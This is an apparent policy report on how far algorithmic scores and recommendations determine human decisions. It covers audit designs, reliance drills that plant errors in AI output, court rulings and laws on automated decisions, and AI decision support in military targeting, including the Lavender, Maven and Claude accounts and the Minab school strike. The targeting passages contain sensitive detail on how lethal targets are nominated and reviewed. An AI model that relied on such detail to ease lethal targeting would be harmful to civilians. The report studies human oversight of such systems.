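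| | Recommendation unchanged | Recommendation reversed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First official | 49 of 50 (98%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 94 points |
| Second official | 49 of 50 (98%) | 48 of 50 (96%) | 2 points |

The recommendation determined about 94% of the first official's outcomes and hardly any of the second's. With only 50 files in each group, a difference of two percentage points could easily be chance, and a mid-range result would have a margin of error of about 20 points either way. The auditor also has to choose how far to move the advice, because changing a score from 51 to 49 is a much weaker test than changing it from 95 to 5.

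In practice, officials would soon notice that half the recommendations were wrong. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advising, warns that a rise in a tool's false positives might itself change how much people rely on it. A real audit would work better if it spread a few reversals across many officials.

The auditor could randomise by case, by official or by office, three designs that *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (2026) distinguishes. Randomising by case gives the most comparisons for a given number of people, but what an official learns from one case may affect their decision in the next. Randomising whole offices reduces that problem but requires many offices. The paper also records whether studies measured how an algorithm's effect changes as people see more of it, which matters because a one-day audit could miss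 habits that take months to form.

To rerun a case, the auditor has to reconstruct what the official saw. That requires the file as it stood when the decision was made, the recommendation and score, the software version, and the order and wording of the information on the screen. The log should also record the outcome, how long the official spent on the case, and her reasons. Discretion in advising is hard to study from outcomes alone, and *Discretion in the Loop* recommends keeping the algorithm's outputs together with descriptions of how advisers used them.

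If the official records her own judgement first, the agency can also count how often she switches to the software's answer, without falsifying anything. *Man and machine* describes a laboratory study by Grgić-Hlača and colleagues in which participants changed their predictions after algorithmic advice in 7% of cases. But people may be more reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it, so this method could understate the influence of advice in normal use.

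### Why auditors can't reverse live advice

Reversing a recommendation in a live bail hearing would mean deliberately misleading a judge about whether someone should go free, and the person who might be jailed as a result would have had no say. De-Arteaga and colleagues say that a randomised field trial to study wrong scores in child-welfare screening would not be ethically feasible.

The software fault in Allegheny County had accidentally created something close to the test. The system labelled a call as a mandatory investigation if its score was high enough, though a supervisor could approve an exception. Workers sent 66% of the labelled calls for investigation, compared with 57% of the calls that had the label only because of the fault. The fault also hid the label from some calls that should have had it. Workers investigated these at about the same rate however low the displayed score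 was, which suggests that the score made little difference to their decisions in such cases.

The fault did not occur at random, though, so the calls it affected may have been unusual. After the county introduced the software, workers investigated 71% of the calls that deserved the label, up from 58% before. The tool may also have changed how workers approached serious calls in general, even if an individual score often changed nothing. A test that varies only the score would miss that effect.

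Where the stakes are lower, an organisation may be able to plant bad advice safely. In *Monitoring Human Dependence On AI Systems With Reliance Drills*, Hunter, Moulange and colleagues (2024) propose exercises in which investigators secretly impair an AI's output and see whether the user notices. They compare this to the fake scam emails companies send to their own staff. For example, a hospital could insert a medical error into an AI-drafted reply to a patient and stop the email if the doctor approved it.

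The investigators first decide what kind of mistake to plant and how confident they are that they can stop the drill before it does harm. Afterwards they check for damage, explain the exercise to the user and correct any over-reliance, starting with a simple warning. A surprise drill during normal work gives the most realistic result but carries the most risk. Hunter and colleagues think that risk is always too high in nuclear command and control, where they would allow drills only in a separate training environment. Unlike the full counterfactual test, a drill shows only whether people catch bad advice, not how often good advice determines what they do.

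Withholding advice is easier to justify than falsifying it, at least while nobody knows whether the advice helps. The Dane County researchers withheld an algorithm's recommendation in some real bail hearings. Showing the recommendation did not significantly improve the judge's decisions, so the people whose cases were decided without it do not seem to have lost much. *Better Together?* (2025) reports a field experiment with algorithmic support in child protection.

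An experiment of this kind can appear to show no effect when effects in opposite directions cancel out. The judge released about 75% of people without a deposit whether or not the recommendation was visible, but agreed with the recommendation 5.6 percentage points more often when it was. The tool seems to have had more effect on who had to pay a deposit than on how many people did. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai and Jiang, 2020), an earlier analysis of preliminary data, also found little overall effect, but it found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards men whom it rated as risky. An auditor should therefore count changes in each direction separately.

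### Influence before the final choice

All of these tests vary or withhold the recommendation, so they can miss influence that comes earlier. Suppose the software selects ten of six hundred applications for the careful official, who ignores which one it recommends. An auditor who moved the "recommended" label among the ten would see no change in her choice and conclude that the software had no influence. But if the auditor replaced all ten applications with others, the official would have to choose a different project.

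The ResQu score has the same gap if the auditor includes only the recommendation among the system variables. If the official is equally likely to choose any of the ten regardless of the label, her score is 1. If the auditor also includes the shortlist, and all six hundred applications had an equal chance, the cut to ten removes 64% of the uncertainty and the official's score falls to 0.36. Douer and Meyer's general formula allows the shortlist to be included because it covers everything the system collected and analysed. But the auditor can only do the calculation if the agency has kept a record of the full pool.

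*AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that only tells a person which information to use for a prediction. Such a system makes no recommendation that an auditor could reverse, so to test its influence, the auditor would have to change which information the person uses and see whether the prediction changes.

An agency could audit the earlier stages in the same way as the recommendation. It could add to the shortlist a few applications that narrowly missed it, without marking them, and see how often officials choose one. It could also shuffle the order, or give some officials the full applications instead of the summaries. If officials chose an added application in 20 of 50 rounds, the filter would be determining many awards. If they never did, the filter would probably be saving them time and rarely removing an application they would have chosen.

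Changing one thing at a time can still miss the software's influence. Suppose the summary and the "recommended" label both favour the same project, and either would be enough to persuade the official. If the auditor changes only one of them, the other still persuades her. The auditor would find no influence in either test, although the software had determined the outcome. Some rounds of the audit therefore need to change both at once.

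## When the law treats a score or recommendation as a decision

Legislatures usually draw the line with a phrase that courts must then interpret, and rarely require anyone to measure how much a recommendation influenced an outcome. The best-known phrase is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law. It gives people the right "not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An organisation may still make such a decision if a contract with the person requires it, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person explicitly consents.

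Noguera (2024), in *Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*, writes that until December 2023 companies generally understood the word "solely" to exempt from the rule any decision that a person signs, because such a decision no longer rests on software alone.

### The SCHUFA case

The Court of Justice of the European Union changed this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). The case began when a lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German company that sells credit scores. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its methods in broad terms, but withheld the factors behind the score and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions.

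OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who declined to order SCHUFA to do more. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score could itself be an automated decision. The answer mattered because people subject to an automated decision can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". If the lender alone had made the decision, SCHUFA did not have to give OQ that information, and the lender could not, because it did not know how SCHUFA had produced the score.

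The Court of Justice ruled on 7 December 2023 that a score can be a decision. It read Article 22 of the GDPR as setting three conditions: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have legal or similarly significant effects. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the court read the word broadly enough to include calculating the probability that someone will repay a loan. The second condition was met because software alone calculated that probability. For the third, the court relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". When a lender "draws strongly" on a score, the agency that calculates it is already making an automated decision.

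The court therefore looked for human involvement in the scoring rather than in the refusal. Noguera says a bank employee made the final refusal, although the judgment mentions only the bank. On the court's reasoning, SCHUFA's position would have been the same if an employee had read the score and signed the refusal letter.

The court's other reason was that a narrower reading would make Article 22 easy to circumvent. If scoring counted only as preparation, a company could base its decision on a score it couldn't explain, while the company that produced and understood the score would not count as having made a decision.

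Under the ruling, a credit agency whose customers rely heavily on its scores may still produce them, but only under one of the exceptions in Article 22. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted whether German law provided one, because the relevant statute regulates how companies use scores but not how agencies create them.

### What "almost all cases" can show

The ruling depends on the bank's behaviour, which, like an override rate, may not show whether the score caused a decision. A bank might refuse nearly all low-scoring applicants because of the score, or because its own staff found the same unpaid debts. Separating these explanations would take a counterfactual test, but the Court of Justice did not have to separate them, since the question it received was already about a lender that drew strongly on the score.

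The finding also concerns only low scores, so the same product at the same bank could be a decision about some applicants and information about others. Suppose a bank refuses 196 of 200 applicants with low scores and, for other reasons, 240 of the 800 with high scores. The score appears to determine the outcome for nearly every low-scoring applicant. But a high-scoring applicant whom the bank refused because she had just lost her job has little reason to blame SCHUFA.

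In *To Score Is to Decide* (Verfassungsblog, 2023), Nathan Genicot welcomes the ruling but criticises it for making an adviser's legal status depend on what its client does. OQ's score was 85.96%. If one lender refused everyone below 90% and another treated the score as one factor among ten, SCHUFA would be making a decision about her by sending the score to the first lender but only informing the second, although it did the same calculation for both. Genicot adds that an agency has to tell people about automated decisions before it processes their data, when it may not know how its clients will use the result.

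In *Key takeaways from the CJEU's recent automated decision-making rulings*, Bird & Bird lawyers Boardman and Lölfing dispute the factual premise. They argue that credit agencies' contracts typically tell lenders not to rely on the score alone. But such a clause shows only what lenders promised, whereas the Wiesbaden court made a finding about what happened. An agency can't supervise every lender, but it could ask them what share of low-scoring applicants they refuse. It is much better placed to find out than an applicant with a refusal letter, so there is a good case for making it bear the risk.

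Genicot suggests treating every credit score as a decision, whoever uses it. He points to the American Fair Credit Reporting Act, which requires agencies to disclose people's scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores. OQ would have got much of what she wanted under that rule without a court having to decide who refused her the loan.

### How far the ruling reaches

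Boardman and Lölfing report that Hamburg's data protection authority saw the ruling as applying to AI-based decision systems in general. They think this goes too far, because many AI outputs are only one factor among several. They also think the ruling might not apply where the affected person could get an explanation anyway. Noguera expects the ruling to influence health care, insurance, housing and employment. In the American hiring case, Workday argues that its customers make the decisions, which is essentially SCHUFA's defence, though an American court has no reason to apply Article 22.

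The Court of Justice returned to the subject in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about ten euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to reach the result, and that a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that it might be enough to tell her how far different personal data would have changed the result. This resembles the counterfactual test, but it varies the facts about the applicant and does not examine how the company responded to the score. A company that claims trade secrecy now has to show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the two sides' interests.

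### The other thresholds

Other laws draw the line in different places, and their wording differs enough that the same software can fall under one and outside another.

| Rule | Threshold | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | "based solely on automated processing" | In force |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision" | In force since February 2026 |
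| California privacy rules | "replace human decisionmaking or substantially replace human decisionmaking" | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, Article 6(3) | Exempts systems "not materially influencing the outcome of decision making" | Main duties originally due in August 2026; the European Commission proposed a delay to December 2027 at the latest |
| Colorado's 2024 act | "substantial factor" in a consequential decision | Repealed before it took effect |
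| Colorado's 2026 act | "non-de minimis factor" that "affects the outcome" | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| New York City's Local Law 144 | "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making" | Enforced since July 2023 |

The GDPR, British and Californian tests depend on what the human did, while those in the AI Act and Colorado's laws depend on what the software did. New York's wording could be read either way. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting the GDPR's Article 22 as a list of situations in which automated decisions are allowed, but its draft kept the word "solely".

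### Tests of human involvement

Even before SCHUFA, courts had begun to check whether a human reviewer had a real role in a decision. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on the case of drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated after its software flagged suspected fraud. Uber said that staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their role to be little more than symbolic and applied Article 22. The case is borderline under the article's word "solely", because people took part but Uber could not show that they had contributed anything.

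The British act puts that approach into statute. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider how far the decision relied on profiling, which is the automated evaluation of a person. Ministers can also make regulations on whether particular kinds of involvement count. The act is more permissive than the GDPR because it generally lets organisations make significant decisions automatically if they inform people and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

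If a British bank orders a clerk to refuse anyone whose score is below 90%, the clerk can't change the result. The clerk's involvement is therefore probably not meaningful, and the bank has made an automated decision. But the bank then has the duty to explain the decision, and it may not know how the credit agency calculated the score. The SCHUFA ruling closed this gap in the EU. British courts may take the ruling into account but don't have to follow it.

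Under California's rules, software counts as substantially replacing human decision-making when a business uses its output to make a significant decision without human involvement, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). Human involvement requires a reviewer who knows how to interpret the output, analyses it along with any other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision on that basis. An earlier draft also covered software whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but California's privacy agency dropped that part in 2025.

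An official who approves the top project after reading two sentences would fail this test if the full application contained anything relevant. A recruiter who opens every application and spends 15 seconds on each is a harder case. Reviewing 10,000 applications this way takes about 42 hours, so one week of one person's time might take the whole process outside the rules. A regulator or court would have to decide whether 15 seconds amounts to analysis, and could not do so just from a log showing that the recruiter opened each file.

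Shortlists should be easier to classify. If software rejects 590 applicants and a recruiter carefully assesses the remaining ten, the recruiter was involved in only ten decisions, and nobody analysed anything about the other 590 applicants. The Californian test therefore covers pre-selection if the regulator treats each rejection as a separate decision and doesn't look only at who was hired.

Many organisations fall outside California's rules regardless of what their reviewers do. Zweifel-Keegan notes that the rules apply only to businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, hold data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn more than half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. Colorado's act has no such size thresholds and covers non-profit organisations.

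### The AI Act's exemption and its oversight rule

The EU's AI Act lists uses it treats as high-risk, including filtering job applications and assessing creditworthiness. Article 6(3) exempts a system in a listed area if it poses no significant risk of harm, including by not materially influencing the outcome of decisions. The system must also do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve the result of a completed human activity, detect departures from earlier decision patterns without replacing the human assessment, or do preparatory work for an assessment. A system in a listed area that profiles people is always high-risk.

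Software that finds duplicate job applications is an easy case for the exemption. Software that writes a two-sentence summary of each candidate is a harder case, even though it looks like preparation because a recruiter still reads the summary and chooses. Under the recital that explains the exemption, an exempt system has no impact on the substance of the decision, and choosing what to mention in a summary can affect the decision greatly, as the e-book experiment suggests. If the summary also evaluates the candidate's reliability or performance, the software is profiling and can't use the exemption.

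The provider makes this assessment itself. It must document its reasoning before it sells the system and show the documentation to a regulator on request, but it does not need anyone's agreement first.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires the provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or reverse that output. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article describes as the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output", particularly when a system makes recommendations for human decisions. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

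Awareness is a modest goal, since even doctors with AI training did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors. Article 14 doesn't specify what share of wrong recommendations an overseer should catch, so a provider could comply by including warnings and an override button without testing whether anyone uses them properly. The act has stricter rules for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. With some exceptions, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

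Under the two articles together, a provider that concludes that its software has no material influence does not have to guard against over-reliance on it. But that influence depends partly on how much users over-rely on the software, and the provider has to judge it before anyone has used the product.

### Colorado's two attempts

Colorado passed its first AI act in 2024. It covered systems that made consequential decisions, such as those about jobs and housing, or were a "substantial factor" in them. The act defined "substantial factor" loosely. As Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* explains, a system only had to assist with a decision and be capable of altering it. A résumé-sorting tool that a recruiter glanced at and ignored could have met that test, because it could have altered the decision.

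The act never took effect. Its start had been postponed to 30 June 2026 when x.AI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued to have it declared unconstitutional. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that the federal government joined the case. On 14 May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement. It was expected to start on 1 January 2027 unless the lawsuit delayed it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* reports that the new act drops the old one's impact assessments and risk-management programmes and relies mainly on notices and individual rights.

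Colorado's act applies when software "materially influences" a consequential decision. The output must be more than a trivial ("de minimis") factor and must affect the outcome, for instance by "constraining, ranking, scoring, recommending, classifying". Unlike its predecessor, the act requires actual influence. It leaves the Colorado Department of Law to say how that influence would be established, and the department's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) asked the public to choose between two answers.

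Under Standard 1, an output is trivial only if its effect on the outcome was "trifling, trivial, or incidental". It is not trivial merely because other factors mattered more. Under Standard 2, an output is trivial if it was not a substantial factor, which may be the case when independent information played a significantly larger role. The abandoned 2024 phrase "substantial factor" thus reappears in Standard 2, where it narrows the law's reach instead of widening it as it did in the old act.

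Both standards presume material influence when the final decision was consistent with an output about a person and either the decision-maker saw that output or the software used it to screen what the decision-maker saw. This presumption covers many of the cases that human-involvement tests can miss. When software removes an applicant from the pool, for example, the outcome is consistent with the software's output, and the employer would struggle to rebut the presumption if nobody had read the application.

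To rebut under Standard 1, a company needs evidence that the reviewer judged independently of the software, such as a judgement recorded before seeing the output. Under Standard 2, it needs evidence that the reviewer analysed substantial other information consistent with the outcome, and had the authority and expertise to decide on that basis. The careful grant official who agreed with the software 99 times in 100 could satisfy Standard 2 with her notes on the applications, even if she had always looked at the ranking first.

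Someone swayed by the software could perhaps also meet Standard 2. The radiologists who followed wrong suggestions about mammograms had the images in front of them, the expertise to read them and the authority to disagree. Of the evidence listed in Standard 2, only an outcome inconsistent with the other information would count against them, and in a close case either reading might seem consistent with the image. Byte Back (2026), a privacy law blog, expected companies to find it easier to argue under Standard 2 that their tools fell outside the act. The choice of standard would determine whether the act covered some of the most common recruiting tools, according to Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*.

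The state's revised draft of October 2026 adopted Standard 2. Writing for the US Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) approves of that change but still objects that the presumption confuses correlation with causation. He argues that a trained reviewer who independently reaches the same answer as the software triggers the presumption, so the rule "penalizes accuracy rather than measuring it."

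He is right that agreement doesn't prove influence, as the Dane County trial showed. But a presumption only determines who must produce the evidence, and the employer, not the rejected applicant, has the files. The burden falls mainly on companies whose reviewers are independent but keep no record of it. Privacy advocates have the opposite complaint. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) told the state in October that many of the draft rules would let companies keep avoiding responsibility.

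Colorado's definition excludes tools used solely to summarise, organise, translate, draft, route or present information for human review. This exclusion may matter more than the choice of standard. Under that wording, the act would not cover a recruiter's summariser, even though it can favour a candidate without issuing a score.

Once the act applies, the company must tell a person who gets an unfavourable decision what part the software played. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026) also requires the company to describe the role of any human reviewer. In one example, an employer explains that it gave an automated score the same weight as its interviewers' scores. This explanation is more informative than a bare notice, but scores with the same weight can still differ in influence.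 If interviewers give nearly everyone seven out of ten and the software's scores range from one to ten, the software will largely determine the ranking.

### New York City's self-applied test

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to have them audited for bias every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify candidates. The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making", and employers judge for themselves whether their tools meet that test. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection then defined the phrase narrowly. A tool is covered only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgement.

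An employer can therefore avoid the law by changing how much weight it gives the software's score. If the score counts for 40% and two interviews for 30% each, the law applies. If each counts for a third, the score no longer outweighs the others and the law may not apply, though the same people might well be hired. It is even simpler for an employer to describe the score as "one input among many", which hardly anyone outside the company can check.

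In *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers for the required documents, much as a job applicant would. They found audit reports from 18 employers (4.6%) and notices to candidates from 13 (3.3%).

The other employers were not necessarily breaking the law. Some may have used no automated hiring tool, and others may have used one but decided, perhaps correctly, that people kept enough discretion for the law not to apply. The investigators may also have missed documents that were hard to find. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell whether an employer with no posted audit is exempt or violating the law. The study provides little evidence of how many employers broke the rules, but it shows that the rules gave applicants very little information.

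A later official review, published by the New York State Comptroller in December 2025, had better access and found more reason for concern about the city's enforcement. The city department mostly waited for complaints, and had received two in about two years. Candidates are unlikely to complain about a tool when the main sign that it exists is a notice the employer decided not to post. When the department reviewed 32 companies itself, it found one case of non-compliance, while the Comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases at the same companies. The auditors did not prove violations, but two public bodies would be unlikely to differ so much if the threshold were easy to apply from outside.

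### Narrow and broad thresholds

Companies can easily see how to avoid a narrow test. If the rule covers only decisions made without a human, they can hire a reviewer. Rules that define meaningful involvement make this more expensive, because the reviewer needs authority, knowledge and time. But regulators still have to establish how the reviewer reached the decision, or at least what the reviewer viewed and did on screen, and most companies don't keep the records needed to do so.

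Broad tests work poorly for simple tools. A landlord's spreadsheet might mark "refuse" beside anyone who earns less than three times the rent. The spreadsheet would pass any test of influence, since changing the mark would change the outcome. Yet the landlord chose the rule, can state it in a sentence and would get the same answer by hand. Crenshaw wants Colorado to exclude such fixed cut-offs. California's rules exclude calculators, databases and spreadsheets, as long as they don't replace human decision-making.

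Excluding a tool because it is simple could also be a mistake. A cut-off of 90% on SCHUFA's score is a one-line rule, but the score comes from a model that the bank can't explain. The landlord's spreadsheet is different because a person chose the criterion and can defend it. An exclusion would be safer if it covered only tools whose inputs are plain facts, such as income, rather than another system's predictions.

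How broad a threshold should be also depends on what the law requires once it is met. Article 22 prohibits a decision unless an exception applies, so reading it too broadly could stop banks from using accurate scores. Colorado mostly requires companies to give notice, explain unfavourable outcomes, correct data and offer human review. If its law applies to a few simple spreadsheets, some landlords will send unnecessary letters. A broad test is easier to defend when mistakes lead to extra notices rather than a ban, though people who get such letters with every application may soon stop reading them.

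The Colorado Department of Law's *Colorado Privacy Act Rules* distinguish three kinds of processing, solely automated, human-reviewed and human-involved, instead of drawing a single line between advice and decision. Processing is human-involved only if a person meaningfully considers the data or the output and has the authority to change or influence the result. If a reviewer does less, the processing is only human-reviewed, and people keep the same right to opt out of profiling as they have when no human takes part. A company can refuse an opt-out only when the processing is human-involved, so adding someone who just clicks "approve" does not allow it to refuse.

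## AI recommendations in military targeting

Legislatures wrote these laws for civilian life, and the EU's AI Act expressly exempts systems used only for military purposes. But an officer who approves a strike can be in a similar position to the grant official. The officer receives a file with a recommendation, and other people or software have already decided what the file contains. The consequences of a mistake are far worse, and there is less public evidence because armies keep their logs secret. Much of what outsiders know therefore comes from anonymous sources, and governments dispute some of it.

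### The targeting cycle

Military doctrine describes targeting as a cycle. Blanchard and Bruun condense American, NATO and Australian versions into four phases.

| Phase | What people do | What decision-support systems do | What autonomous weapons do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objectives | Commanders set the goals | Little so far, though wargaming software may influence goals indirectly | Nothing |
| Target identification | Staff list and prioritise targets and choose weapons | Nominate and rank targets, help plan attacks, estimate civilian harm | Nothing |
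| Execution | Forces find the target and attack it | Track targets, suggest available weapons | Identify, select and attack targets |
| Assessment | Analysts judge the results | Help assess damage and write reports | Nothing |

The phases overlap and repeat in practice. Force is used in the execution phase, but the decision to use it can come from any of the first three.

With an autonomous weapon, people decide beforehand what kind of object it may attack, where and for how long, and the weapon then picks the particular object. With a decision-support system, a person decides on the particular target, which often gives people more control. But before that person looks, the software may have nominated the target because someone's daily movements resembled those of suspected fighters, ranked it above others and suggested a munition. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision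 Support Systems*, caution that calling such software "support" implies that it strengthens the human role, when it sometimes weakens it.

The American Patriot air-defence system can either advise or decide, depending on its mode. In manual mode, the software detects and selects a target and the operator decides whether to fire. In auto-fire mode, the system engages the selected target without the operator. The equipment is the same in both modes, so nobody could classify a Patriot battery just by inspecting it. Blanchard and Bruun conclude that policymakers may have to classify uses instead of systems. That complicates any rule aimed only at autonomous weapons.

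Two accidents during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show that a missile system can shoot down friendly aircraft whether or not a person authorises the shot (Paul Scharre, *Army of None*, 2018). In the first, Patriot software classified a British Tornado as an incoming anti-radar missile. The crew had about a minute to decide and authorised the shot, which killed both airmen. Days later, another Patriot unit readied its launchers in response to a false missile track. Its system was in auto-fire mode, and it launched at an American F/A-18 and killed the pilot. A rule requiring manual mode might have prevented the second accident, but not the first, because that crew had authorised the shot themselves.

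### Gospel and Lavender

In November 2023, a few weeks into the war in Gaza, Israel's army published a short description of Gospel, software it uses to recommend buildings and other structures as targets to an intelligence researcher. The army described the goal as a "complete match" between Gospel's recommendation and the researcher's own identification. Like a low override rate, a close match could mean either that the software is good or that researchers have stopped checking its recommendations.

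A source told the magazines +972 and Local Call that the targeting unit worked like a factory and had no time to examine a target in depth. Aviv Kochavi, a former army chief of staff, described on the record to the news site Ynet an output of a hundred targets a day in the 2021 war in Gaza, which fits the source's account. The magazines quoted Kochavi's figure but gave no error rate for Gospel.

Six Israeli intelligence officers described the Israeli army's Lavender system anonymously to Yuval Abraham of +972 and Local Call for an April 2024 article. They said it gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. At its peak, it marked as many as 37,000 people, though the total depended on where the army set the threshold.

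According to the officers, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and found that Lavender was correct about 90% of the time. The army then allowed staff to adopt Lavender's lists without examining the underlying data for each person. Officers typically spent about 20 seconds on each target, mostly to confirm that it was a man. One said that he had "zero added-value as a human" beyond giving a stamp of approval.

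The army denied that it uses AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one. It said that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people it may attack, and that army directives require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that it is lawful.

These accounts contradict each other about what Lavender was for. They conflict less about the 20 seconds, because the army's reply describes a rule requiring an independent examination, and the officers' claim about how long reviews took could be true even with that rule in place. The army has not published review times or error rates that would let outsiders compare the rule with what people did.

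If the officers' error rate held for the whole list, Lavender wrongly marked about 3,700 of the 37,000 people. Checking that a target was a man would find few of those mistakes. The officers mentioned people who shared a militant's name or had been given a phone a militant once used, and most such people would pass the check.

The list was short enough to review more slowly. Reviewing all 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each and about 6,170 hours at ten minutes each. Fifty analysts could finish the longer review in 15 or 16 working days. The army may not have had 50 suitable analysts to spare, and the list kept changing. But the war had lasted six months by the time the article appeared, so the pace looks more like a choice about staffing and priorities than a requirement of the software.

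Another Israeli system, Where's Daddy?, reportedly uses mobile phone locations to alert operators when a chosen person reaches a given place. It is used in the execution phase, after Lavender has helped identify targets. Both systems only supply information, but if an officer spends just 20 seconds between the identification and the alert, the process is close to that of an autonomous weapon, with the officer's involvement as the one added step.

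### Maven and Claude in Iran

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. The main American targeting software is Palantir's Maven Smart System. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes a single program in which staff plan strikes by clicking and dragging, reducing hours or days of work to minutes. Maven can suggest targets and help staff rank ways to attack them, accounting for factors such as fuel and munitions.

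Reports differ about what Claude, Anthropic's language model, did within Maven. According to Albergotti, it scanned and summarised relevant documents, and language models were far from being able to make targeting decisions. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* repeats earlier reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

The difference matters because a model that suggests targets helps determine which options officers consider, while one that summarises documents influences how they see options that came from elsewhere. But the reports may be describing the same work, since Maven can suggest targets and a journalist might credit Claude with something that Maven as a whole produced.

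Many of the first day's targets were probably already known. Albergotti's sources say that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Fixed sites come from lists that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Maven may have done more to rank and package those sites than to discover them.

### Eighty-six seconds

One reviewer who approved 1,000 targets in 24 hours without a break would have about 86 seconds for each. That is about four times as long as the Lavender officers reported spending, but hardly enough to read a short intelligence file, let alone question it.

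None of the reports says that one person reviewed everything, and adding reviewers greatly increases the time available per target. Forty people who each worked twelve hours that day would have almost 29 minutes per target. If an intelligence analyst, a lawyer and an operations officer had to review each target in turn, each would have under ten minutes. If the same forty people had started ten days before the war, they would have had almost five hours per target. Albergotti's sources say that human reviewers would also have looked over the targets in the last 24 to 48 hours.

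Parallel review helps less with the final approval if one commander has to give it. A commander who spent ten hours of the first day only on approvals would have 36 seconds for each of 1,000 targets. In practice, commanders can delegate approval or approve targets in batches, and they may rely on careful work by their staff. The formal approval then depends on what the staff checked.

The figure of 1,000 also refers to suggestions. Nobody has published how many of them people rejected, how many became strikes that day, or how long anyone spent reviewing them. The Decoder cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that American forces hit more than 3,000 targets in the first days and that human review of lethal decisions was underfunded. That makes hurried review more plausible, but it doesn't show how long people spent on each target.

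### The Minab school

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the buildings hit on the first day. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults died there, while American senators, in a July letter from the Office of Senator Schiff (2026), cited reports that at least 175 people died, about 120 of them children.

The school stood beside an Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps naval base and had once been inside it. Satellite images from 2013 show a single compound, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. Images from 2016 show a fence between the school and the base, and a separate entrance to the school.

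The American records were out of date. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* explains that the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) maintains a database of possible targets, in which each site has a "basic encyclopedia" number. Military agencies and commands are supposed to keep the intelligence under each number current. The New York Times' *US at fault in strike on Shajarah Tayyebeh school in Iran* (2026) reports that, according to people briefed on the military's preliminary findings, the DIA's coding still labelled the school a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received it.

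It isn't clear what the military thought the building was. The Decoder's summary of a *Los Angeles Times* report says the database listed it as a naval facility. One person told The Washington Post (2026) that officials had identified it as a factory and approved it as a target. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area, but didn't know whether the missile had missed the depot or officials had mistaken the school for it.

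In 2019 an analyst noticed that the site had changed and flagged the changes in a digital intelligence tool, but the tool had no link to the official target database, so the note never reached commanders. Staff reviewed the building several times afterwards without updating its entry. The database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual data entry. Its automated replacement is years late, and the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, pointed out long-standing deficiencies in 2020. Old data was already a familiar problem in Syria in the mid-2010s, when some target data was 10 or 20 years old.

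### Conflicting accounts of AI's role

In March, Albergotti's sources, who included former military officials, blamed the people who had built the target list. The sources thought AI probably would not have made this mistake, because it can compare more images and documents than human analysts. Officials who spoke to The New York Times (2026) also thought the strike probably resulted from a common human error in wartime.

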